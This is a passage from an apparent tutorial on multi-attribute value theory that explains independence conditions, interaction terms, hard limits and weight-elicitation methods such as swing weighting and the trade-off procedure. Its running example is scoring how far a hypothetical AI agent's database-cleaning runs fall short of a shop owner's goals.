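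Utilities add only if the attributes are additively independent, a condition that goes back to Peter Fishburn's work in the 1960s. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, define it with two coin tosses. Suppose half of one agent's runs are perfect, and the other half leave 40 duplicates and send 200 stray emails. Another agent leaves 40 duplicates in half of its runs and sends 200 stray emails in the other half. Each problem is equally frequent with both agents, so every weighted sum gives them the same average. Additive independence requires the owner to be indifferent between them. An owner who can cope with either problem alone, but not with both on the same morning, would choose the second agent, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

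An average can also represent a total. If the owner runs the agent every morning for a year, the average divergence multiplied by the number of runs is the year's total damage, whatever the owner's attitude to risk. This holds only if the damage from each run doesn't depend on the other runs. It might not hold for lost customers, for example, because a shop might lose one a month without anyone noticing but get a bad name if it lost twelve.

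### Testing independence in an interview

An interviewer can test preferential independence with a few comparisons. Suppose the shop also has a nightly backup that a careless agent might delete, so whether the backup survives is a fifth attribute.

1. Find an indifference between two attributes. With the backup intact, no stray emails and no waiting, the owner compares a run that loses one genuine record with a run that leaves some duplicates. The interviewer varies the number of duplicates until the owner finds the two runs equally bad, say at ten.
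2. Change a third attribute by the same amount in both runs. Now each run also takes an hour.
3. Ask whether the two runs are still equally bad.
4. Restore the third attribute and repeat with the others.

An hour's wait is equally unpleasant in both runs, so the owner probably still has no preference. Two hundred stray emails in both runs may not create one either. But if both runs delete the backup, the owner will almost certainly prefer the ten duplicates, because the lost record can no longer be restored. Preferential independence fails here because the deletion changes which run the owner prefers, even though it would cancel out in a weighted sum.

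Preferential independence must hold for every group of attributes, and the shop's original four form 14 groups, not counting all four together. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that analysts don't need to test every group when the attributes have enough levels. They can test a chain of overlapping pairs instead, which here is duplicates and records, records and emails, and emails and waiting. If the trade-off within each pair doesn't depend on the other attributes, independence holds for every group. Four attributes require three sets of questions, and each additional attribute adds one more.

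To test for difference independence, the interviewer asks whether saving a genuine record is a bigger improvement when the backup is gone than when it is intact.

Tests with gambles take longer. To test whether a person's attitude to risk on one attribute depends on the level of another, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest fixing the second attribute at three evenly spaced levels. At each level, the person names the certain outcome they consider as good as a coin toss between two levels of the first attribute. If the three answers match, allowing for reasonable errors, the analyst can assume independence. Every version of the test needs this allowance. An owner whose answer moves from ten duplicates to eleven was probably imprecise, but a jump from ten to eighty is reason to change the model.

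### A lost record and a deleted backup

The backup example is easier to analyse with numbers. Suppose the owner rates the possible damage on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Owner's rating | Sum of separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Record lost, backup intact | 1 | 1 |
| Backup deleted, record intact | 2 | 2 |
| Record lost and backup deleted | 10 | 3 |

Deleting the backup alone leaves the shop without one until the next backup runs. When both happen, nobody can restore the record, and the damage is more than three times the sum of the damage from each alone.

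Let x be 1 if the agent lost the record and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if it deleted the backup and 0 otherwise. Dividing the ratings by 10 gives a divergence score from 0 to 1:

d = 0.1x + 0.2y + 0.7xy

The last term is an interaction, which adds to the score only when both things go wrong. It contributes 70% of the worst possible score, and a weighted sum of the individual differences cannot represent it.

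How much harm the omission does depends on how the evaluator uses the score. If these are the only two attributes and the evaluator only ranks runs, the sum does no harm, because its scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are in the same order as the true values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. But the sum gets the gaps between outcomes wrong. It always adds 0.1 for losing the record, when the true increase is 0.1 with a backup and 0.8 without one. It also gets averages wrong. Suppose one agent does no damage in half of its runs and loses both the record and the backup in the other half. Another agent loses only the record in half of its runs and only the backup in the other half. The true averages are 0.5 and 0.15, but the sum gives both agents 0.15.

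Adding a third attribute can also make the ranking wrong. If each leftover duplicate adds 0.01 in all circumstances, a lost record is as bad as ten duplicates when the backup exists and as bad as eighty when it doesn't, so no fixed pair of weights can match both ratios.

"The weight of a record" is also ambiguous here because it depends on the starting outcome. Starting from a perfect outcome, losing the record adds 0.1 to the damage and losing the backup adds 0.2, for a total of 0.3. Starting from the worst outcome, recovering the record removes 0.8 and recovering the backup removes 0.9, for a total of 1.7. If the damage were additive, both totals would be 1. An interviewer who measures the swings from only one end will get plausible numbers and no warning that anything is wrong.

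### Remedies and what they cost

According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame failures of independence almost entirely on badly chosen attributes. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white with fish seems to violate independence, but the attribute the diner cares about is how well the wine suits the food. Morton similarly advises analysts to combine options that can't be rated separately into one item, such as coffee and milk for someone who dislikes black coffee.

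In the shop, the better attributes are "records permanently lost", "restoration work" and "time without a backup". On the owner's scale of damage, having to restore a record counts as 1, a day without a backup as 2, and a permanent loss as 8. Losing the record while the backup exists scores 1, deleting the backup alone scores 2, and doing both scores 2 + 8 = 10, so the sum is now correct. With three attributes instead of two, the owner has to provide one more value function and weight. The evaluator also has to work out from the state diff whether a missing record is recoverable, and must avoid penalizing the same loss twice, which is also a risk with linked fluents.

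Redefining attributes can go too far. A single attribute called "overall damage" would satisfy every independence condition, but the owner would have to judge each combination of mishaps as a whole, which is the task that separate attributes were supposed to simplify.

Changing the formula is another option. In the multiplicative form, each attribute keeps its own weight, and a single constant k governs all the interactions. For the record and the backup:

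1 + kd = (1 + 0.1kx)(1 + 0.2ky)

With k = 35, this reproduces all four outcomes. If both things go wrong, for example, the right side is 4.5 × 8 = 36, so d is 1. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, and k is calculated from them, so the owner supplies only one more number than for a weighted sum. A positive k on a damage scale means that problems make each other worse. On a value scale, the weights are 0.8 and 0.9 and k is about −0.97. Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain that a negative constant on a value scale means the attributes are substitutes, which fits a record and its backup.

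Using the same k for every pair of attributes can distort the scores. Suppose the formula also includes duplicates, and leaving all forty does damage of 0.4 by itself. With k at 35, a lost record and forty duplicates would together score 1.9, nearly twice as much as permanently losing a customer. The multiplicative form also requires mutual preferential independence, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so a sum can reproduce any ranking the product gives. The multiplicative form corrects the gaps and averages, but it can't represent preferences that failed the interview test.

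Dyer and Sarin's theory permits the multiplicative form if the attributes are preferentially independent and satisfy weak difference independence. The second condition means that the other attributes may change the size of improvements in an attribute, but not how those improvements rank by size. *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, a 1997 note, showed that the theorem needs an additional technical condition.

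The multilinear form is more flexible and gives every combination of attributes its own constant. Three attributes need seven constants, four need 15 and ten need 1,023. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that, for four or more attributes, Keeney and Raiffa advise using only the additive and multiplicative forms, which need fewer constants.

Generalized additive models put the interactions only where the owner needs them. They add up values for groups of attributes instead of single attributes, an idea that Fishburn had developed by 1967. The shop's score could be:

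d = f(records lost, backup) + g(duplicates) + h(emails) + m(waiting)

The function f is a table with a separate entry for each combination. With zero to five records lost and the backup either intact or deleted, it has 12 entries, and the owner must rate 11 of them after setting the perfect outcome to 0. Separate functions for records and backup would need six ratings, so allowing for the interaction takes five more. The number of ratings grows quickly with the size of the group. Five true-or-false attributes that all interact need 31 ratings instead of five. Groups may overlap, so the backup could also share a group with another attribute, but the interviewer then has to avoid counting the backup's own contribution twice.

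Redefinition is the best remedy for the shop because it uses the reason for the interaction and so needs only one extra judgement. A generalized additive model makes sense when the interview test shows that two attributes interact but nobody can explain why.

### Limits that no gain can offset

Some owners will refuse any trade-off. They may say, for example, that no number of cleared duplicates would make up for sending customers' payment details to a stranger. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a similar example of a firm comparing an ordinary software investment with an investment in the cocaine market. There may be no profit high enough to make the cocaine investment as attractive as the software one.

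Such a refusal doesn't always rule out a weighted sum. If every attribute has a limited range and a data leak has a weight above 0.5, perfect scores on everything else can't compensate for it. The formula fails when the other attributes have no upper limit. With the greenhouse weights of 1,000 for the fire and 1 for each flowerpot, 1,001 misplaced pots are worse than the fire. Raising the fire's weight only raises the number of pots needed to outweigh it. Someone who thinks no number of pots could matter as much as the fire violates the Archimedean condition.

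An evaluator can enforce a hard limit by rejecting every run that breaks it and using weights to rank the rest. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of choosing an office, the consultant first discards every office that fails certain requirements, then trades off commuting time, size and rent among the five that remain. The evaluator can instead use a lexicographic ordering, which compares runs on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. If the most important attribute is how much data a run leaked, this ordering can still rank two runs that both leaked data, while rejection would discard both.

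Such limits are useful for two reasons. First, the owner has probably never had to compare a data leak with clerical work, so any finite weight is partly a guess, and if the weight is too low, an agent can offset a serious leak with good clerical work. To set a limit, the owner only has to decide whether an outcome is acceptable. Second, some harms fall on people other than the owner. Customers gain nothing from a clean database, so the owner's willingness to trade their privacy for it may not be a proper basis for the score.

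The main argument against hard limits is that no agent has exactly zero chance of leaking data. Suppose one agent leaks in 1 run out of 10,000 and clears every duplicate, while another leaks in 1 run out of 11,000 and clears none. A lexicographic ordering that puts leak risk first ranks the useless agent higher, and would do so however small the difference in risk. Few owners would agree with that ranking, and anybody who lets an agent work on a customer database has already accepted some risk of a leak in return for convenience. Test results can also make the ranking wrong. In a trial of 200 runs, each agent has about a 98% chance of showing no leak, so in the rare trial where one does leak, the ordering may put the safer agent last through bad luck.

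Limits can also conflict. If the only way to stop a leak is to delete records, an agent that must never leak data and never lose records has no acceptable action, and the owner still has to decide which breach is worse. A limit may also treat exposing one invented test customer the same as exposing the whole customer list.

Defenders of limits can reply that the limit should apply to the probability of a leak, for example at most one leak in 100,000 runs. The frequency limits in Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework already permit this. Such a limit removes the absurd preference for the useless agent, as long as both agents meet it. But somebody has to choose 100,000 instead of 10,000, and the sensible way to do that is to compare the harm of a leak with what it would take to prevent one, which is a trade-off.

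A hard limit is therefore most defensible for judging a single run, where the leak either happened or didn't and the evaluator can describe the breach precisely. For choosing between agents that all carry some small risk, a large finite weight is better. The evaluator should also report how often each agent leaks next to its total, so that an owner who disagrees with the weight can judge that risk separately.

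## Eliciting weights with swing and trade-off questions

If the owner's answers pass the independence tests, a weighted sum can represent their preferences, but the tests do not determine the weights. An interviewer asks about weights only after choosing the attributes, setting a range for each and then building the value functions, because the questions refer to the ranges and some also rely on the value functions. In the interview below, the shop has no backup, so lost records cannot be recovered, and the owner's preferences have passed the tests for preferential and difference independence.

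### Attributes and ranges

Morton suggests finding attributes by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The shop's interviewer might show the owner several finished runs and ask what makes one better than another. The list of attributes should cover everything the owner cares about, count nothing twice, and leave out anything that cannot differ between outcomes. For example, if the agent has no access to the email account, the list should omit "emails sent to customers by mistake", even if the owner cares a lot about avoiding them.

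The Government Analysis Function guide suggests considering a hierarchy when there are more than about seven attributes. The owner weights the attributes within each group and then the groups, and the analyst multiplies each attribute's weight by its group's weight. If damage to the database has a weight of 0.7 and lost records have a weight of five-sevenths within that group, lost records have an overall weight of 0.5.

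Each attribute then needs a worst and a best level. The analyst can take these from the observed runs (a local scale) or set them in advance (a global scale). The shop's ranges are global. The database held 40 duplicates at the start, and the owner thinks five lost records, 200 stray emails and an hour's wait are about the worst this agent could do. A test that keeps receiving new agents needs a global scale, because on a local scale every new worst run would change a range and therefore the weights. If a later run loses eight records, the analyst can extend the value function below zero (to −0.6 on a straight line) instead of repeating the interview.

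*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) restricts each range to levels that good results on other attributes can offset, so the weights don't cover a data leak that the evaluator treats as a hard limit.

### Value functions by midvalue splitting

Midvalue splitting, which Keeney and Raiffa introduced, finds points on a value function by repeatedly dividing an improvement into two equally valuable parts. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, set it out in five steps, which would go like this for waiting time:

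1. The interviewer gives the worst level, 60 minutes, a value of 0 and the best level, no wait, a value of 1.
2. The interviewer proposes 30 minutes as the midpoint. The owner disagrees, because someone who has to wait half an hour will find other work anyway, so cutting the wait from 30 minutes to none is worth more than cutting it from 60 to 30. At 20 minutes, the two improvements seem equal, so a 20-minute wait has a value of 0.5.
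3. The same question about each half gives a value of 0.25 at 36 minutes and 0.75 at 8 minutes.
4. As a check, the interviewer asks whether going from 36 minutes to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 8. If it isn't, the owner reconsiders the 20-minute answer.
5. The analyst plots the points and joins them up. The Government Analysis Function guide considers straight lines between the points adequate in most cases.

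The owner only has to say when two improvements are equally good, without rating either one numerically. The question is safe to ask here because the owner's preferences passed the test for difference independence. However, an interviewer who suggests a midpoint first can bias the answer towards it, which is a reason to let the owner propose one unprompted.

Splitting works badly for lost records because nobody can lose two and a half records. For attributes with few levels, Morton asks a person to imagine waking up to find that their house has moved to the best zone of the city, then to imagine that it moved only part of the way. The person says how big the second happiness is as a fraction of the first. The shop's owner could imagine all five lost records coming back, then only four. If four would bring 80% of the relief, losing one record has a value of 0.8. The interviewer can check this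 by asking whether getting the first four back is worth four times as much as getting the last one back.

An answer of 80% fits a straight line, and the calculations below use straight lines for all four attributes to keep the arithmetic simple. Morton warns that automatically rescaling a measure to run from 0 to 1 does not represent anybody's preferences. An evaluator who uses straight lines should at least ask the owner whether the fifth lost record is as bad as the first.

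### Why "how important?" has no definite answer

Suppose the owner thinks that losing one genuine record is as bad as leaving 20 duplicates. How much more important lost records are than duplicates still depends on the amounts being compared. One lost record is 20 times as bad as one duplicate. Over the full ranges, the ratio is 2.5, because losing five records is as bad as leaving 100 duplicates and the worst case for duplicates is 40. Runs A and B differ by one record and ten duplicates, so the difference in records matters twice as much. All three ratios describe the same preferences, and an owner asked only how "important" each outcome is may be thinking of any of these comparisons, or none of them.

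Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They also quote Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron, who wrote in 1994 that SMART, a popular rating method Edwards had developed in the 1970s, was "not intellectually acceptable" because it neglected ranges. The UK Treasury's supplementary guidance on appraising public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), prohibits analysts from deriving weights from relative importance alone.

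Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the US Military Academy, found that students said they understood the role of ranges but then went back to rating importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range.

### Swing weighting in the shop

Swing weighting specifies the size of each change being compared. In Morton's version, a buyer is stuck with a house that is as bad as possible in every respect, and a fairy godmother offers to improve one thing at a time. Similarly, the shop's owner imagines a run that left all 40 duplicates, lost five genuine customers, sent 200 stray emails and took an hour.

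The interviewer first asks which of these the owner would fix if they could fix only one, then which they would fix next, and so on. The owner picks the lost records, cannot choose between the duplicates and the emails, and puts the wait last. The interviewer then gives the most valued swing a score of 100 and asks the owner to score the others relative to it. The owner gives 40 to the duplicates, 40 to the emails and 20 to the wait. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the weights.

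| Attribute | Swing | Swing score | Weight | Run A's penalty | Run B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine records lost | 5 to 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 1/5 × 0.50 = 0.100 |
| Duplicates left | 40 to 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 10/40 × 0.20 = 0.050 | 0 |
| Emails sent by mistake | 200 to 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes the user waits | 60 to 0 | 20 | 0.10 | 15/60 × 0.10 = 0.025 | 10/60 × 0.10 = 0.017 |
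| Total | | 200 | 1.00 | **0.075** | **0.117** |

Run A now has the lower divergence score, although it was far behind on the plain count of wrong records, at 10 to 1. The Government Analysis Function guide warns that only differences between total values are meaningful, not their ratios, because the zero point of the value scale is arbitrary. Ratios of divergence scores are meaningful because each score is itself a difference, the value lost relative to the best levels. Run B therefore fell about 1.6 times as far short of those levels as run A.

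The curved value function for waiting would change the scores to 0.090 and 0.129, which hardly affects the gap. The function for lost records matters more. Run A wins as long as the first lost record accounts for more than about 12% of the damage from losing five. Under a linear function its share is 20%, and for an owner who would have to check the whole database after a single loss, it would be higher.

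In *Best-worst Tradeoff method*, Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) regard the lack of a consistency check as a serious shortcoming of swing weighting. The interviewer can add a check by asking the owner to compare groups of swings, a technique that Parnell and Trainor call the balance beam. For example, the scores imply that saving the five records (100) is better than clearing the duplicates and preventing the emails together (80). If the owner disagrees, at least one score is wrong.

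Another check is to convert the weights into everyday amounts. These weights make one lost record as bad as 20 leftover duplicates, 100 stray emails or an hour's wait. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for a loss on another. If the owner would rather wait all afternoon than lose one customer's record, the conversion has exposed a mistake that was hard to see from the weights alone.

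### When the range changes

Suppose the owner learns that a badly behaved agent could lose 50 records instead of five. With a straight-line value function, the swing is now ten times as large, so on the old scale its score should be 1,000, while the other scores stay at 40, 40 and 20. (An interviewer who keeps the top score at 100 would get 100, 4, 4 and 2, which give the same weights.)

| | Weight of lost records | Run A | Run B | Better run |
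|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 5, original weights | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.117 | A |
| Range 0 to 50, new weights | 0.91 | 0.014 | 0.021 | A |
| Range 0 to 50, original weights | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.027 | B |

With the new weights, both scores are 5.5 times smaller because the worst possible run is now much worse, but their ratio is unchanged. In the last row, the evaluator has widened the range but forgotten to change the weights. One lost record now covers only a fiftieth of the range, so its penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.01. In effect, a lost customer record now counts as much as two duplicates instead of 20, and run B wins even though neither the runs nor the owner's wishes have changed.

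This mistake is easy to make in software that rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 using the worst result seen so far. One run that loses 50 records would then make each record lost in other runs count for little in the score.

The weights can also be adjusted when the ranges shrink. If the owner only wants to compare runs A and B, the ranges become one lost record, ten duplicates and five minutes, with scores of 20, 10 and about 1.7. The weights are then 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, so run A scores 0.37 and run B scores 0.63. Stray emails get a weight of zero because neither run sent any, so the zero doesn't show that the owner is indifferent to them.

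### Features that are either true or false

For a true-or-false feature, the swing is the change from one value to the other. There are no intermediate levels, so the interviewer can skip the value function and elicit the weight directly. Morton treats a house's character as a yes-or-no feature, and the buyer values gaining it at 0.30 of the most valued swing, which is a fall in price from £220,000 to £120,000.

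Suppose the shop's owner has a saved search that the merge might break, and scores the swing from broken to working at 10. The scores now add up to 210, so a broken search adds 10/210, or about 0.05, to the divergence score. Each leftover duplicate counts for one point and each lost record for 20, so the owner considers a broken search as bad as ten duplicates and half as bad as a lost record. The weights in a weighted goal state divergence could come from questions like these, one for each fluent the person cares about.

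Owners should score a flip by how bad it would be, not by how likely it is. A greenhouse fire shouldn't get a low score because fires are rare. If a fire happens, the achieved state records it, and the penalty should reflect the full damage. Rarity already affects an agent's average, because few runs incur the penalty.

### The trade-off procedure

Some owners find it hard to say that one improvement is worth 40% of another. The trade-off procedure, also from Keeney and Raiffa, avoids that question by shrinking the more valuable swing until it is worth exactly as much as the smaller one. As Sun and colleagues describe it in their 2026 paper, the person first ranks the swings. Let B be the attribute with the most valued swing and k any other attribute. The person then compares two outcomes:

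- In one outcome, k is at its best level and everything else is at its worst.
- In the other, B is at some level x and everything else is at its worst.

The interviewer varies x until the person finds the outcomes equally good. All the attributes at their worst levels have a value of zero and drop out of the weighted sum, and k at its best has a value of 1, which leaves:

w_k = w_B × v_B(x)

With n attributes, n − 1 such equations and the rule that the weights sum to 1 determine all the weights.

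In the shop, B is lost records. The interviewer describes a run that cleared every duplicate but lost five records, sent 200 stray emails and took an hour. The alternative is a run that left all 40 duplicates, with the same emails and the same wait, but lost fewer records. The owner finds the two equally bad when the alternative run loses three. On a straight line, losing three out of five has a value of 0.4, so the weight of duplicates is 0.4 times the weight of lost records. The owner also answers three for the emails, and four for the wait, which gives ratios of 0.4 and 0.2. The weights sum to 1, so:

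w_B × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1

The weight of lost records is therefore 0.50, and the others are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the same as with swing weighting. The example was built to give exact answers. A real owner might prefer one run at three lost records and the other at four, with no exact match in between. The interviewer can then vary the number of duplicates instead, which allows a finer answer because duplicates have 40 steps and lost records have only five.

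Weights derived from trade-off answers, unlike those from swing scores, depend on the shape of the value function, so an error in that function carries over into the weights. Morton's house buyer is indifferent between 500 square feet for £180,000 and 700 square feet for £220,000. On the buyer's curved value function for cost, £180,000 has a value of 0.5, so size gets half the weight of cost. A straight line would have given £180,000 a value of 0.4, and the same answer would have produced a different weight.

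The basic procedure asks only as many questions as it needs, so the answers cannot contradict one another. Keeney and Raiffa therefore recommended extra questions to check for consistency, but Liang and colleagues object that nobody has said how many to ask or which ones. In the shop, an obvious extra question compares duplicates with waiting. The weights imply that clearing 20 of the 40 duplicates is worth as much as saving the hour. If the owner thinks clearing ten would be enough, the two estimates of the weight of waiting differ by a factor of two, and the owner has to reconsider one of the answers.

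Liang and colleagues turn this into a method called the best-worst trade-off. The person trades off the most valued swing against each of the others, then each of the others against the least valued swing. A program finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all the answers. Sun and colleagues tested it in 2026 as a remedy for the bias that can arise when every question adjusts the same attribute.

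### Ratings, matrices, ratios and words

Other methods ask for less precise answers, or for answers in a different form.

| Method | What the owner provides | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Points for each attribute | The owner has the ranges in mind |
| Swing weight matrix | A level of importance and a level of variation for each attribute | Everybody understands the levels in the same way |
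| Analytic hierarchy process | A ratio from 1 to 9 for every pair of attributes | Ratios of importance have a meaning |
| Best-worst method | The same kind of ratio, but only for pairs that include the most or the least important attribute | Ratios of importance have a meaning |
| MACBETH | A word, from "very weak" to "extreme", for the difference between two outcomes | Stronger words always mean larger differences |

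Direct rating is the quickest method. If the interviewer reads out the worst and best levels and the owner keeps them in mind, the points amount to swing scores. Otherwise they are importance ratings, with the ambiguity described above. The Government Analysis Function guide also describes direct rating of options on a single attribute, but rates its rigour as limited because it mixes up two judgements. If an assessor gives run A 70 out of 100 for "tidiness", it is unclear whether the assessor miscounted the duplicates or doesn't mind them.

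The swing weight matrix makes people consider the range explicitly. Its columns show levels of importance and its rows show levels of variation, and stakeholders place each attribute in a cell. An attribute must get more weight than any other attribute that is lower on one dimension and no higher on the other. Parnell describes using the matrix in a 2005 study that rated about 100 US Army bases on 40 attributes. Three experienced analysts spent several hours defining "importance" and settled on how hard it would be for the Army to change the attribute. Land for manoeuvres got the highest weight because the Army could hardly buy more. A senior decision maker questioned the low weight for urban combat training facilities, which he considered critical, but accepted it when the analysts explained that the Army could build them anywhere.

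In that exchange, the matrix produced a reason that outsiders could examine, but the officer's everyday sense of "important" had nothing to do with the matrix's definition. The level of variation is also hard to judge. One of Parnell and Trainor's colleagues said of variation, "You explain it, they seem to get it, and they forget." In the shop, 200 emails can't usefully be called a larger variation than five customers until someone says how much each matters, which is what the weight was supposed to express.

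In the analytic hierarchy process, respondents give a ratio for every pair of attributes, where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme. Four attributes need six comparisons and ten need 45. The method calculates weights even from contradictory answers, which the Government Analysis Function guide says can have unpredictable consequences. Morton notes that decision analysts also criticise the method because it can produce rank reversals, in which an unrelated third option changes the order of two others. The standard form uses neither value functions nor swings.

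*Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method* (Rezaei, 2015) reduces the number of questions. The person names the most and least important attributes and makes only the comparisons that involve at least one of them, which takes 2n − 3 comparisons, or 17 for ten attributes. Suppose the shop's owner rates lost records 3 times as important as duplicates or emails and 5 times as important as waiting, and rates duplicates and emails each twice as important as waiting. (On the swing scores the first two ratios would be 2.5, but the scale has only whole numbers.) These answers conflict, because they also imply that lost records are 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as waiting. The method sets the weights to minimize the largest discrepancy between any answer and the corresponding ratio of weights. Here the largest discrepancy is 0.17, and the weights are 0.526 for lost records, 0.186 each for duplicates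 and emails, and 0.102 for waiting.

These weights are close to the swing weights only because the example assumes the owner was thinking of the full ranges. According to Liang and colleagues, the best-worst method encourages people to consider ranges beforehand but doesn't build them into the comparisons. In *Best-Worst Method*, a review of the method's first decade, Rezaei (2026) describes the answers as ratio-scale statements of relative importance. An evaluator can fix both ratio methods by asking how many times as valuable one swing is as another, instead of how many times as important one attribute is as another.

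In MACBETH, a person describes differences in words instead of numbers. Morton's house buyer calls the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive house "extreme", and the difference between the two cheapest "very weak". A program then uses linear programming to find scores that fit all the statements, and flags contradictions, such as strongly preferring A to B and B to C but only weakly preferring A to C. The program can produce weights in the same way from statements about swings. Many sets of numbers usually fit the same words, so the program's numbers are a starting point that the person should adjust. MACBETH suits an owner who is reluctant to give numbers but is willing to answer a fairly large set of comparisons.

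### Swing scores as probabilities

A score of 40 is usually taken to mean that one improvement is worth 40% as much as another, a kind of judgement that some economists distrust. In *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, Troffaes and Sahlin (2017) interpret the score in terms of choices between gambles, and they were surprised not to find this interpretation in earlier work.

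Take the worst possible run, and call it r₀. Let r_d be the same run with every duplicate cleared, and r_L the same run with no records lost. The owner can have r_d for certain, or a gamble that gives r_L with probability α and r₀ otherwise. If α is close to 1, the owner takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0, the owner takes the certain outcome. Suppose the owner is indifferent at α = 0.4. The worst run has a utility of 0, so the gamble has a utility of 0.4 times the weight of lost records, and the certain outcome has a utility equal to the weight of duplicates. The two must be equal:

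w_d = 0.4 × w_L

A swing score of 40 gives the same equation. The full set of weights comes from repeating the question for emails and waiting, then dividing each probability, including the 1 for lost records, by the sum of them all.

However, an owner who dislikes risk may feel that clearing the duplicates is worth 40% as much as saving the records, yet refuse to give up the certain improvement unless the gamble has a 60% chance of success. Weights based on 60% reflect the owner's attitude to risk and suit an average over many runs, provided that additive independence holds and the single-attribute functions also come from gambles. Weights based on 40% suit describing how far one finished run fell short. An evaluator should not mix the two kinds of answer in one formula. Morton also cautions that many people are not used to thinking in probabilities and find questions about gambles confusing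 and irrelevant.

Troffaes and Sahlin discuss the common objection that the questions involve only extremes. This objection also applies to ordinary swing weighting and the trade-off procedure. The shop's owner has probably never seen a run that went wrong in every way at once, and may have little idea how they would feel about fixing one part of it. In an example about removing an invasive species from a water system, Troffaes and Sahlin instead start from the best state and make one attribute slightly worse at a time. They consider small changes from a normal state easier to compare. They also let people answer with a range of probabilities, not just one.

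Starting from the best state is natural when scoring agents, because the expected state is the one the owner knows. The interviewer can ask how many leftover duplicates, in an otherwise perfect run, would be as bad as one lost record. If the answer is 20, half the swing on duplicates equals a fifth of the swing on lost records, so duplicates again get 0.4 times the weight of lost records. Asking from both the worst and best states is better still, because clearly different ratios would point to an interaction like the one between the lost record and the deleted backup.

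### Whom to ask

Morton distinguishes decision makers, who have the authority to commit resources, from experts, who know about the options, and stakeholders, who can affect the decision or are affected by it. In the shop, the owner is the decision maker and should supply the weights. A database engineer can say how many records a faulty merge might destroy and whether anyone could rebuild them from old invoices. These facts determine the ranges and inform the owner's answers, but they don't show how much a customer is worth to the shop. The Government Analysis Function guide likewise advises that experts should not express preferences as experts, although one person may hold both roles.

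The customers who would receive the stray emails are also stakeholders. The owner's score of 40 for the emails may account for an afternoon of apologies and some lost goodwill, but not the irritation of 200 people. If the score is meant to reflect harm to everyone, the evaluator must also ask the customers, or at least someone who represents them. Asking the owner to guess for them is easier, but the guess comes from the person who benefits from the agent's work.

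People rarely give the same weights. Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each person spreads 100 points over the attributes, taking into account each attribute's range. People with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on the order of the attributes. Everyone then assigns points consistent with this order, and the analyst averages the results. The analyst records any remaining disagreement and checks whether it affects the outcome.

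Averaging makes more sense for a group that has to reach one decision, such as the partners in a shop, than for a test that serves many separate shops. Suppose another owner can easily re-enter any lost record from paper files, and gives the lost records a swing score of 10 instead of 100. For this owner, run A scores 0.136 and run B scores 0.048, so B is better. Averaging the two owners' weights gives 0.106 for A and 0.083 for B. The averaged score therefore favors run B for both owners, including the one who cannot get a lost customer back. Publishing a separate score for each type of owner would serve both better.

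Even in a careful interview with the right person, an attribute that nobody mentions gets a weight of zero, and people overlook many of their own objectives, as the business students did. The weights also reflect what the owner believes. If the owner wrongly thinks the accountant keeps copies of all customer records, the score for lost records will be too low. No consistency check will detect the error, because all the answers rest on the same false belief.

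As Sun and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, there is also no objectively true value function to compare the answers with, because people construct many of their preferences while answering the questions. Perfectly consistent answers show that the owner followed one line of thought throughout the interview. Only repeated questioning can show whether the owner would give the same answers to a differently worded question or to another interviewer.

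## Laboratory experiments on the stability of elicited weights

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked the same people about the same options in several ways, or changed one detail of a question, and compared the resulting weights. Participants considered jobs, apartments, ways of crossing a city, sites for nuclear waste and candidates for a kidney transplant. None of the experiments below involved an AI agent's work. Few people have had to weigh a lost customer record against an hour's wait, while most have paid rent and know what a long commute is like, so a shop owner's answers about an agent could be less stable than the participants' answers.

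### Sensitivity to range

In a weighted sum, an attribute needs more weight when its range is wider. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people make this adjustment and devised an index to measure it. The index is 1 if the weight changes by as much as the theory requires, and 0 if it doesn't change at all. They obtained weights both by asking people directly for ratios between attributes and by using regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, though regression came closer to the theory. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, so people made about a third of the required change on average.

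*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings of importance with swing and trade-off weights in two experiments. An index of how much the weights responded to an attribute's range was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights. Fischer argues that people take more account of the range when a question makes them compare gains on one attribute with gains on another, which a rating of importance does not. Trade-off questions also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did. Fischer treats this as a bias, but since nobody knows the participants' true weights, the other methods could equally have given that attribute too little.

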